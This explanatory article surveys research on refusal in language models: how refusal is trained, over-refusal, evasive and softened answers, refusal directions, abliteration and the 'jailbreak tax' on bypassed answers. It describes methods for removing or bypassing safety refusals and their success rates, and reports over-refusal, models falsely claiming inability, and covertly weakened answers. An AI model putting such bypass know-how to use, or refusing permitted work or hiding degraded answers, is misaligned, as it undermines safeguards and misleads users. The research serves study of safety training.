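# Refusal and content in language models: what a model writes once it stops refusing, and how instruction wording shapes it

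## What is refusal training, and what can go wrong after a model agrees to answer?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, picks one, and repeats. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants also train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with violence. Researchers usually report this behaviour, called *refusal*, as a rate, which is the share of test requests that the model declined. The rate doesn't measure the quality of the model's other responses. A model that does not refuse may answer correctly, but it may also change the subject or get the facts wrong, and some responses avoid the facts so politely that a reader hardly notices.

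### How a model learns to refuse

Training runs in stages. In *pretraining*, developers have the model predict the next token across a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. Most of what the model can later state about history or medicine comes from this stage. The result is a *base model*, which continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

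*Instruction tuning* comes next and uses a far smaller set of requests, each with a good response to imitate. *Refusal training*, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, often starts here: developers mix in harmful requests whose model response is a refusal. The mathematics is the same for both kinds of example. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets it out, training gives each example a loss and makes the average loss as small as possible. For one example the loss is

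$$\ell(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the response to imitate, $n$ is its length in tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to each token given the previous ones. The average runs over ordinary examples and refusals together. No term in the formula represents harm, so training treats a refusal like any other response to imitate. The same paper, citing Bianchi and colleagues (2023), reports that making about 5% of the data refusals is often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

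Many developers then add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the traditional approach at OpenAI as teaching a boundary: full compliance on one side, outright refusal on the other, with the reward depending on whether the model refused correctly. (OpenAI has since changed the reward so that a safe partial answer can score well.)

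Training a model to imitate refusals can also cause *over-refusal*, which is declining a legitimate request because it resembles a forbidden one. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of this problem to the stock apology that opens most refusals in training data. They trained four base models, each with roughly seven to nine billion weights, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. In one version, the safety responses opened with a refusal and then gave reasons; in the other, they gave only the reasons. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the full version, answered 39% of a set of harmless questions that contained alarming words. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and mentioned possible harm or damage. Trained on the reasons alone, it answered 71% of the same set and explained how to blow up the balloon. It also became slightly less safe, since its compliance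 with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set but rose from 2% to 6% on another. The models were small and this training used few examples, so the percentages will not carry over to commercial assistants, but they show that a fixed opening phrase can have a large effect on over-refusal.

Models also refuse when they lack the knowledge to answer, and developers can train this kind of refusal separately from safety refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the two orders of training. Training safety refusal first and knowledge refusal second produced high rates of safety refusal but substantially reduced general ability and the number of correct answers. The reverse order preserved both. A model's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence of which kind of refusal has occurred, because models sometimes say they can't do things that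 they demonstrably can. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) is about these false claims of inability.

### Refusals that do not come from the model

A request can fail even if the model doesn't refuse it, because companies also use *filters*, separate programs that check requests or responses. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases. When the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. When an input check rejects the request, the developer receives an error code. When a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) stops a response while the model is writing it, the service attaches a special stop reason. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, such a stop can come before the first word or partway through, and developers can have the service pass the request to another Claude model, which then answers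 the user.

Isaac and Gervais point out in *Ablating Safety* (2026) that a filter can block or rewrite an output without changing the model's computation. Safety training, by contrast, changes what the model itself tends to write. A block by a filter is therefore poor evidence of what the model would have written, and it may not even be evidence that the request was harmful. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably benign. To users, this "safety margin" looks like the model refusing reasonable requests.

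*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that, as a safeguard, the newly released model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and the company said it would make the safeguard visible. Until then, affected users saw an answer with no refusal or filter message, so anyone counting refusals would have recorded compliance.

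### One request, six outcomes

Suppose a historian asks for a plain account of the Amritsar massacre of 13 April 1919, including who gave the order, what the soldiers did, and how many people died. The request is legitimate and the facts are in standard reference works. Three properties of the response matter. *Willingness* is whether the model attempts the task, and refers to its behaviour, not its desires. *Competence* is whether the attempt is correct and usable. *Specificity* is how fully the response states the particular facts, acts or details requested.

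The responses in the table are constructed illustrations. No model wrote them.

| Outcome | Constructed response | Attempts the task? | Correct? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't provide descriptions of mass violence." | No | – | No |
| Deflection | "Amritsar remains a painful subject, and societies still struggle with how to remember colonial violence. Which aspect of remembrance interests you?" | No | – | No |
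| Softened account | "In April 1919 a gathering in Amritsar was dispersed by force. Regrettably, there was considerable loss of life." | Yes | Yes, as far as it goes | No |
| Fluent but false account | "On 13 April 1919 Sir Michael O'Dwyer led 200 cavalrymen into the garden and ordered them to charge. The official inquiry counted 60 dead." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Incoherent account | "Dyer the garden was of April fired because exits, the crowd the crowd the 1919 troops of the crowd" | Barely | No | No |
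| Concrete, accurate account | "On 13 April 1919 Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer led soldiers into the Jallianwala Bagh, a walled garden where thousands of unarmed people had gathered. He gave no warning and ordered the soldiers to fire. They fired 1,650 rounds in about ten minutes. The official inquiry counted 379 dead; the Indian National Congress estimated about 1,000." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The false account is the most likely to mislead readers, because it is as specific as the accurate one and reads just as well. O'Dwyer governed the Punjab at the time but was not in the garden, there was no cavalry charge, and the death toll is invented. A historian of the subject would catch these errors at once, but a student might not.

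*Softening* means replacing concrete or strong language with milder, vaguer or more formal language, without refusing. The softened account leaves out Dyer by using a passive verb, and it says "loss of life" instead of mentioning the shooting. It contains no false statement, but it answers none of the historian's three questions.

*Deflection* covers any response that neither refuses nor does the task, such as a summary, a lecture or a change of subject. It occurs outside constructed examples. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) examined replies to opinions that people had posted on an internet forum and found a pattern of selective engagement, in which a model discussed only the least contested element of a post. Models replied to a complaint about political hypocrisy by saying that online discussions can become heated. People deflect too, and *CLaC at SemEval-2026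 Task 6* (2026), which sorts politicians' interview answers, uses separate labels for ignoring a question, for starting on topic and then making a different point, and for an answer that is too general. The last is close to softening, although a general answer need not contain mild words.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge a response by what it provides rather than by whether the model says it is refusing, because models sometimes say they refuse and then supply the material, or agree and then don't supply it. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%, and a filter blocked 2%. In the remaining 77%, the model replied without providing what the prompt asked for. About a tenth of these replies never directly said that the model would not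 do the task, and 39% supplied some substitute content. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) grades substitutes separately, as "alternative" on a scale of none, alternative, partial and full, and counts an answer as full even if it comes with warnings.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classifies responses that sound cooperative but are deliberately vague as a form of refusal, because they create an "illusion of compliance". In one of its test cases, a humorist is collecting classic jokes for a coffee-table book. A response of this kind might give him some remarks on why certain jokes last, but no jokes. The classification makes sense if the question is whether the user got the content. But a single refusal rate then combines open refusals with evasions that the user may not notice, and those call for different remedies. It seems better to use *refusal* only for declining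 and to record vagueness separately, as low specificity. User satisfaction is not a good substitute for measuring specificity, since across 480 participants the vague responses cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals.

### Removing a refusal, bypassing it, and teaching something new

*Refusal removal* changes a model's weights or internal activity so that it declines less often. Some methods act on a *refusal direction*, a component of the model's internal state associated with refusing, which researchers can strengthen or suppress. A *bypass*, or jailbreak, is an input that gets an unchanged model to answer what it was trained to refuse. Isaac and Gervais treat the two as different interventions because a bypass changes the context while refusal removal changes the model, and their side effects may also differ. One side effect of bypasses is the *jailbreak tax*,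 the fraction of a model's original accuracy that is lost in the answers obtained.

Neither intervention is meant to supply missing knowledge. If an obscure massacre is recorded only in a parish register that nobody has digitised, a model that has stopped refusing has nothing to draw on and may well invent the details. *Willing but Unable* (2026), a study of models that write computer code, concluded that removing refusals makes existing capabilities available but does not create missing ones. Getting a model to show knowledge or skill it already has is called *elicitation*. If the historian pasted a transcript of the register into the request, that would give the model new information instead. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice, because further training on examples of good answers may both weaken refusals and teach the subject. If answers improve after such training, a lower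 refusal rate cannot establish which effect was responsible.

### Who needs to tell these apart

Softening is mostly a nuisance for a novelist, but it alters evidence in a court translation and can alter care in a clinic. If a patient reports that her partner choked her and a model's summary records "a physical altercation", the next doctor may not examine her neck. The model has not refused in either setting, and someone who reads only its output has no reason to suspect a problem.

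Security staff more often have the opposite problem: their legitimate work can be blocked because it shares its vocabulary with attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that benign cybersecurity work can trigger its filter. A failed security test therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks skill. Isaac and Gervais note that the cause may also be a safeguard working as intended, over-refusal, a filter that cut the output short, or a fault in how the test presented the task.

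Evaluators have had to choose how to score such cases. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself and stayed at or near the top when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests it had declined. Fable 5's ranking dropped significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures or scored the two models separately. The evaluation software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, records a final stop by a safety classifier under a separate reason, so analysts can tell it from a wrong answer.

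People who assess misuse face the same problem in reverse. They often use an *attack success rate*, the share of test requests for which an evaluator counts a bypass as successful. The evaluator is frequently a *judge*, a program or model that labels or scores responses in place of a human. If the judge counts everything except a refusal as a success, the deflection about remembrance, the invented cavalry charge and the string of broken words each raise the rate as much as the accurate account does.

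## What changes inside a model when its refusals are removed?

As a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, usually several thousand, and each stage of the computation adjusts these numbers. This list, the model's *internal state*, can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers. Many researchers suspect that models represent properties of a text, such as its language or sentiment, as directions. Models seem to represent refusal this way too, at least in part.

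Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a refusal direction in 13 chat models whose weights anyone can download. The models came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, the researchers compared the average internal state on harmful requests with the average on harmless requests. They used the differences between these averages as candidate directions, then tested whether changing the internal state along them changed the model's behaviour.

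Suppressing the refusal direction made models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. When the direction was strengthened, they refused harmless requests too. One model, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous. Suppressing the direction could reduce refusals simply by damaging the model, but damage would not explain why strengthening the same direction produces fluent refusals about yoga.

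The effect varied between model families, however. When each model's standard instructions accompanied the request, a judge counted 78% to 84% of the Qwen models' responses as successes after suppression, but only 4% to 23% of the Llama-2 models' responses. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say that the meaning of the direction is unclear. It may represent harm or danger, or nothing that has a simple name, and the term "refusal direction" describes only the effect of changing it.

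### A worked example with two numbers

Suppression can remove refusal and leave other things alone, but it can also fail to do so. As a toy case, suppose a state has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the refusal direction is (1, 0). The refusal component of the state is then 3. Suppression sets that component to zero and leaves (0, 4).

Later stages of the model read the state by multiplying each number in it by a weight and adding the results. Suppose one reading has the weights (0, 1) and represents a piece of content, such as the date of a treaty. It is 0 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 4 before suppression and still 4 afterwards. A second reading has the weights (0.6, 0.8) and represents how well established that date is. It falls from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0 to 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, because it depends partly on the first number, which suppression erased.

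In general, if $x$ is the state, $r$ the refusal direction and $c$ the direction of the reading (both of length 1), the reading after suppression is

$$c \cdot x' = c \cdot x - (c \cdot r)(r \cdot x)$$

The last term is the loss, which is the overlap between the two directions (here 0.6) times the amount of refusal in the state (here 3), or 1.8. Suppression leaves a reading unchanged only when the two directions don't overlap or the state has no refusal component to remove.

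A check of a modified model can therefore miss this loss. If the state were (0.1, 4), as it might be for a request about baking bread, the second reading would fall only from 3.26 to 3.2. A check that used only such requests would find almost no change, even though the overlap is as large as before. The loss would show up on requests whose states have a larger refusal component, including some that the original model answered without refusing.

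The example also shows why suppression can't supply facts. If the model had never learned the treaty's date, the second number might be 0, and it would still be 0 after suppression.

In real models, two directions can be perpendicular and still affect each other in later stages, because those stages do more than add up weighted numbers.

### Is there only one direction?

Arditi and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests, but models also decline for other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with roughly seven to nine billion weights. Six categories concerned safety, content policy or professional advice. Four covered requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer, needed an ability the model lacked, or treated the model as a person, and the last was over-refusal,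 where a model declines a harmless request.

They found a direction for each category and compared the directions using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the toy example, the refusal direction and the second reading have a similarity of 0.6. In the model they mapped in most detail, typical pairs of refusal directions had similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for the safety and policy categories grouped together, separate from those for refusals about missing information or ability.

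Strengthening any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often a model refused. It refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. The direction from requests that treated the model as a person produced refusals about not being human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Others produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers. The researchers attribute this to a core set of internal features involved in all kinds of refusal, plus many features specific to one style or subject.

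Suppression separated the categories more clearly. Suppressing a safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the four categories about missing information or ability. The historian from the Amritsar example might therefore find that a modified model describes the massacre but still declines to open a scanned document. Suppressing a direction drawn from all 11 categories together turned 70% to 87% of refusals into non-refusals, depending on the model. On that same pooled test, suppressing the main safety direction turned only 2% to 14%, which is less than its effect on safety refusals would suggest.

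*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) also challenges the single-direction account. It describes a search for whole regions of directions that each control refusal, and reports regions with up to five dimensions in every model tested. Each region, called a *concept cone*, contains every combination of a few basic directions that uses no negative weights. A model can thus have many directions that control refusal, and the one Arditi and colleagues found may be one of them.

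These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because they answer different questions: how a model represents refusal, and how much of that representation someone has to change before the model stops refusing. Abliteration is a common name for deleting a refusal direction from a model's weights. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) points out that several dimensions in the representation do not prove that removal needs several directions, since a single change may affect all of them.

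In at least one model, suppressing a refusal direction does not reliably stop refusals and leave the text coherent. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers estimated a refusal direction in three ways and tested each on requests they had not used for the estimate. Suppressing the first direction produced coherent non-refusals in 4% of cases, and suppressing the second produced none. Suppressing the third removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the text incoherent.

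Over-refusal may be harder to isolate than refusal of harmful requests. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), the internal states behind over-refusals vary along substantially more dimensions. This spread suggests that suppressing a few directions may miss some of what drives over-refusal. However, when Joad and colleagues suppressed a safety direction, over-refusal fell almost to zero on their test requests, so the difficulty may depend on the model or on which harmless requests are tested.

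In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traces the concentration of refusal inside a model to the stock openings of refusals in its training data, which Kim and Kim linked to over-refusal. Training on these openings repeatedly pushes the weights in similar ways, producing a compact feature that is easy to suppress. When Labunets varied the openings, the changes inside the model spread over more dimensions, and refusal could become harder to remove. This was a case study of one model with about a billion weights, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

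### Recognising harm and refusing are separate

Since the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, it might represent harmfulness rather than refusal. Suppressing it would then make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three chat models with seven or eight billion weights.

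The researchers read the models' internal states at the last token of the user's request and again after the fixed tokens that chat software adds to mark the end of the user's turn. The useful cases were those in which a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the first point, the states for harmful requests that the model answered mostly resembled those for other harmful requests, and the states for harmless requests that it refused resembled those for other harmless ones. At the second point, the states grouped by whether the model would refuse. The models had apparently registered harmfulness before their states reflected a decision to refuse, and the two did not always match.

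To test cause and effect, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless question, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, the right reply is "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed this reply to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it as "No". For harmful requests, suppressing the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but suppressing the refusal direction did not. These different effects suggest that the two directions are distinct.

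After Zhao and colleagues trained a model on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, it accepted new harmful requests, but its internal harmfulness score hardly changed. Some bypasses also reduced refusal while the harmfulness score stayed high, but persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the score too.

Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions were similar across types of risk. This seems to contradict Joad and colleagues, but the two studies sampled different kinds of requests. Zhao's categories all involved harm, while Joad's also included requests that were only vague or impossible. Joad's safety categories did group together.

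Because judging a request harmful is separate from refusing it, a modified model that no longer refuses may still register a request as harmful while it answers. These experiments measured judgements of harm and rates of refusal, so they don't show whether this leads to warnings or milder wording.

### Side effects on ordinary behaviour

Arditi and colleagues chose directions that changed other behaviour as little as possible, and scores on most standard tests barely changed. Accuracy fell more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, dropping by between 1.0 and 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. The researchers note that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which models often refuse to discuss. In terms of the toy example, such questions may contain more of the refusal component, so suppression removes more.

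A model that scores lower on TruthfulQA after the change may have lost some knowledge, or it may have the same information and repeat popular errors more readily. The wrong answer would look the same either way. To tell which happened, one would have to compare what can be read from the model's internal state with what it writes, before and after the change. Checking that its output on everyday requests has stayed the same would not be enough, for the reason the bread example showed.

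Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects in a task where refusal played no part. He compared two models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B, with modified copies from the same third-party publisher. Each of the four models used a fixed set of analysts' notes to predict whether a share price would rise or fall over the coming week. They made 21,600 decisions in total, covering 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each prediction. The original models made their 10,800 decisions without refusing once, so the modified copies could not differ by answering questions the originals had refused.

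The modified models predicted a rise more often than the originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Each pair received identical evidence, and the difference persisted in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market does not explain it. Better information does not explain it either, because none of the four models showed any skill at prediction.

Removing refusals lowered Gemma's stated confidence by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, a tiny but statistically detectable amount, and raised Qwen's by 0.109. A general increase in boldness would have raised both, so the refusal direction more likely overlaps with different things in different models, although Fafuła did not measure the overlap.

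The wording changed too. Each model had to write a sentence arguing against its own prediction. After the modification, words expressing risk or uncertainty fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per hundred in Qwen's sentences and from 3.7 to 2.7 in Gemma's. Concessions such as "although" became more common, and the sentences grew longer. This evidence is weaker than the result on optimism because Fafuła fixed his list of doubt words only after data had started coming in. The study is a single-author draft that tests one publisher's modifications on one task, in Polish. The publisher has not fully described its method, so some of the effects may come from how it removed the refusals.

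Careless handling can also cause side effects unrelated to refusal. In an earlier pilot, Fafuła had compared two copies compressed with different software, and the modified one seemed to no longer express doubt. With uncompressed copies, the modified Gemma instead reported slightly less confidence than the original. He then discovered that the modified Gemma came with an outdated file for formatting requests, which garbled its instructions, so he discarded and repeated that run. A formatting file may also explain odd behavior in other modified models that users download.

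### Removal reaches some subjects more than others

A model can stop refusing in one subject and keep refusing in another. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied one method of removing refusals to 24 open models, from 0.6 billion to about a trillion weights. They work for a security company that wants models to stop refusing authorised security tests, so they used examples about computer security to locate refusal in the models. The table gives the average fall in refusal when they applied the method to its greatest extent.

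| Subject of the request | Average fall in refusal (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 22.3 |
| Cybercrime | 15.5 |
| Harassment | 14.0 |
| Chemical and biological | 13.3 |
| Illegal activities | 12.3 |
| Copyright | 8.2 |

Refusals of misinformation requests fell most, although the examples were about something else. Hadetskyi and colleagues suspect that refusals in some subjects take less change to remove. Copyright refusals varied most, and in some models they increased. The averages also hide large differences between models. The largest fall was 38.9 points in Qwen3-8B but 1.4 in the larger Qwen3-14B, so size does not predict the result. The type of safety training predicted it better. Other methods could still remove refusals across subjects in models that resisted this one.

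The choice of examples matters because a direction computed from examples captures whatever they have in common, including their subject. Hadetskyi and colleagues saw something like overfitting, in which a modified model answered requests similar to those used to locate refusal but complied less as requests became less similar. They report no measurements of similarity, but one comparison is consistent with the claim. After they modified Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, its refusals of security requests fell from 100% to 7% on the team's own test set. On a set assembled from public benchmarks, refusals of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%. The two sets differ in other ways too, so similarity may explain only part of the gap.

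The toy arithmetic suggests how this could happen. Suppose a second kind of refusal has its own direction, whose cosine similarity with the suppressed direction is 0.6. Suppression removes only the shared part, which is 0.6 squared, or 36%, of the second refusal's strength, and leaves 64%. At a similarity of 0.94, about 12% would remain. Across five models, Hadetskyi and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.94 between refusals about violence and refusals about illegal goods, while security refusals scored between 0.56 and 0.70 with the other subjects on the same test set. Removal aimed at violence should therefore affect refusals about illegal goods strongly and security refusals less.

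These refusal rates come from matching responses against 31 patterns of refusal wording. A deflection that matches none of these patterns would count as compliance, so removing refusals could have a smaller effect than the table suggests.

### What removal leaves in place

Some direct evidence shows that suppressing a refusal direction can leave a model's factual knowledge intact. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and suppression left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged. When the same kind of question called for a written answer, suppression reduced the signs of refusal and made the model more likely to attempt an answer.

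Removing refusals has a less certain effect on a model's learned style. A model's usual tone and vocabulary come mostly from training unrelated to refusal, and suppressing a refusal direction does not undo that training. In preliminary experiments, Arditi and colleagues saw no change in their models' chat personality. But Fafuła's modified models used fewer words of doubt in a task they had never refused, which shows that some aspects of style can change. He counted expressions of uncertainty, though, and a model can sound more certain without becoming more concrete.

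A model that learned to write "there was loss of life" rather than "the soldiers shot them" when describing massacres can keep doing so after its refusals are removed, because nothing in the intervention favours the more direct phrase. It can answer a historian's request that it would have refused before and still use the vaguer wording.

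## Is a model that has stopped refusing able to do the task?

To test whether a model can do a task it used to refuse, researchers have to check its answers and compare them with what the same model could do without refusing. This is hard with harmful requests because few people can judge whether dangerous instructions would work, and developers rarely share a version of a model that never learned to refuse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers.

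### A model that refuses arithmetic

The researchers tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, 1,000 school maths word problems, and some harder competition problems. Most tests used Llama 3.1, an open model that comes in three sizes. The middle size, with 70 billion weights, originally answered 79% of the biology questions and 94% of the school maths problems correctly. The researchers then made it refuse each subject, either by giving it a standing instruction that banned the subject or by training it further on examples of refusals. It refused over 99% of the school maths problems under the instruction and 95.5% after the training.

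They tried eight kinds of bypass on these models and recorded how often the model answered and how often its answers were right. From these figures they calculated the jailbreak tax:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{bypass}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse, and $A_{\text{bypass}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answered after the bypass. If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the tax is (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.90, or one third.

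The tax is calculated only from the questions the model answers, so it means little without the share of questions answered. Suppose one bypass gets answers to 99 of 100 school maths problems with a tax of 91%, and another gets answers to only 20 with no tax. If the model's accuracy was 94% before the bypass, the first yields about 8 correct answers and the second about 19. Their attack success rates, counting every non-refusal as a success, would be 99% and 20%.

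The tax also depends on how easy the answers are to guess, so taxes on multiple-choice questions and on the maths problems are not directly comparable. On a test with four options, guessing gives about 25% correct answers, and a model that started at 79% and was reduced to guessing would show a tax of only 68%. On the maths problems, where a guess almost never succeeds, its tax would be nearly 100%.

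The losses ranged from almost none with some methods to a 92% fall in accuracy on maths with the worst. The largest losses came from methods in which a second model reworded the request, even though the researchers had told that model not to change the question itself. How often a method got an answer was not clearly related to how good the answers were.

A wrong answer could look like careful work, as the false account of Amritsar did. In one problem about a worker paid by the shipment, the correct answer was 20 kilograms. After a bypass, the model wrote out a detailed solution but divided the shipments wrongly among the worker's pay rates and got 7.

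### Why the cheap methods matter

A high tax may arise because making the model refuse damaged the skill, or because the bypass interfered with the model's use of it. Bypasses with a low tax help to decide between these explanations, because no bypass could recover a skill the model had lost.

When the refusals came from an instruction, a second instruction that reversed the ban restored full accuracy in both subjects. This is not very surprising, because neither instruction changed the model's weights. Refusals that came from training are a harder test, but further training on ordinary questions and answers undid them with little loss, which suggests that the skill had survived. This evidence is slightly weaker, because training on good answers could in principle have retaught some of the skill.

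Nikolić and colleagues also tested the models on subjects they had not learned to refuse. The smallest Llama model scored 84% on social science and humanities questions before it learned to refuse maths and 85% afterwards. This makes general damage unlikely, but these scores don't measure the model's ability in maths.

All these refusals were artificial and recent, whereas a commercial model's safety training is longer and more varied. To test ordinary refusals, the researchers reworded school maths problems to mention dangerous objects but kept the same numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, refused 93% of them. As a control, the researchers wrote equally odd but harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions. Two bypasses got Haiku to answer more than 99% of the alarming versions, and the largest fall in accuracy, compared with the unicorn versions, was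 26%. Bypassing ordinary safety training can therefore reduce accuracy too, though the fall in this test was far below the 92% seen with artificial refusals.

### Newer models lose less

For most methods, the tax was about as high on the 405-billion-weight Llama as on the 8-billion-weight one. It also did not consistently rise with harder problems. The most damaging method removed over 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, and even more on school maths.

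*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about capability in newer models. It measured the same fraction for 28 bypasses on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice tests of biology and general science. The study used harmless questions and did not add refusals, so any loss came from the text of the bypass. For each bypass, it kept the best score from ten ways of asking for the answer, and it did the same for the original accuracy.

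The table compares the weakest model with the strongest configuration, which is Opus 4.6 with the most time to reason before answering. Each cell gives accuracy without a bypass, average accuracy with one, and the resulting tax.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% → 39.1% (39%) | 92.4% → 87.3% (6%) |
| Biology knowledge | 82.2% → 55.1% (33%) | 89.9% → 87.8% (2%) |
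| Virology practice | 47.9% → 32.7% (32%) | 71.9% → 67.4% (6%) |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% → 37.5% (30%) | 66.7% → 66.7% (0%) |
| DNA cloning problems | 57.6% → 39.7% (31%) | 97.0% → 73.2% (25%) |
| Average tax | 33.1% | 7.7% |

Most of the remaining tax for Opus comes from the cloning problems. Without them, its average would be about 3.5%. More reasoning increased the tax on these problems even though it improved the model's answers after a bypass. With less time to reason, a bypass lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy on them from 75.8% to 62.7%, a tax of 17%. More reasoning raised both scores, but it raised the score without a bypass more, so the tax grew to 25%.

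The studies probably disagree about model size more because of the bypasses they tested than because of the models. Nineteen of the 28 bypasses disguise the text in a code, which stronger models are better at reading. When Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models, decoding the question successfully correlated strongly (0.79) with answering it correctly. In the earlier study, the methods that lowered performance most had another model reword the request. If the rewording loses or confuses part of the question, a more capable model cannot recover it. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

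The tax also seems to depend on the type of task. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning each test needs by comparing the accuracy of immediate answers with that of answers given after some reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1 percentage point on the biology knowledge test and by 25 on graduate-level science. Averaged over all the models, the tax was 12.0% on the biology test and 21.8% on the science test. This suggests that a model under a bypass can often still recall a fact when it can no longer work through a problem. The researchers call the pattern suggestive, and five tests are too few to establish it.

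They also ran a preliminary experiment on longer work, in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training searched for information, delegated parts of the job and wrote up a result. It scored 58.6% without a bypass. Nine bypasses reduced its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the single-question tests. This version had no refusals to bypass, so the loss must have come from the extra text and instructions. The 40% is a rough figure because there were only 30 tasks per condition and the model followed the disguise only part of the time.

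Both studies used stand-ins for the requests that models actually refuse, and both assume that the losses would carry over. Their combined results still rule out a fixed loss in performance, since losses ranged from zero to nine tenths depending on the bypass, the model and the task. A figure from one combination is therefore a poor guide to another. Earlier findings were also inconsistent. The StrongREJECT paper, which introduced a test for scoring the content of bypass responses, found that bypasses lowered scores on general-knowledge questions, while a study of longer tasks found little loss from the one method it tried.

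### Removing refusals from the model itself

Someone who removes a model's refusals doesn't have to disguise the request, and so can avoid the drawbacks just described. Arditi and colleagues found that suppressing a refusal direction barely changed most standard test scores, and results for newer models are similar. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports accuracy on 1,000 general-knowledge questions for six models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Suppressing a refusal direction changed the score by less than one percentage point in five of them and lowered it by 2.1 points in Qwen3-32B, from 74.7% to 72.6%. Qwen3-32B scored 74.8% when a random direction was suppressed instead, so the small loss may have been related to refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, which includes models from 2026, reports that average scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning,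 instruction following and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points across 42 modified models.

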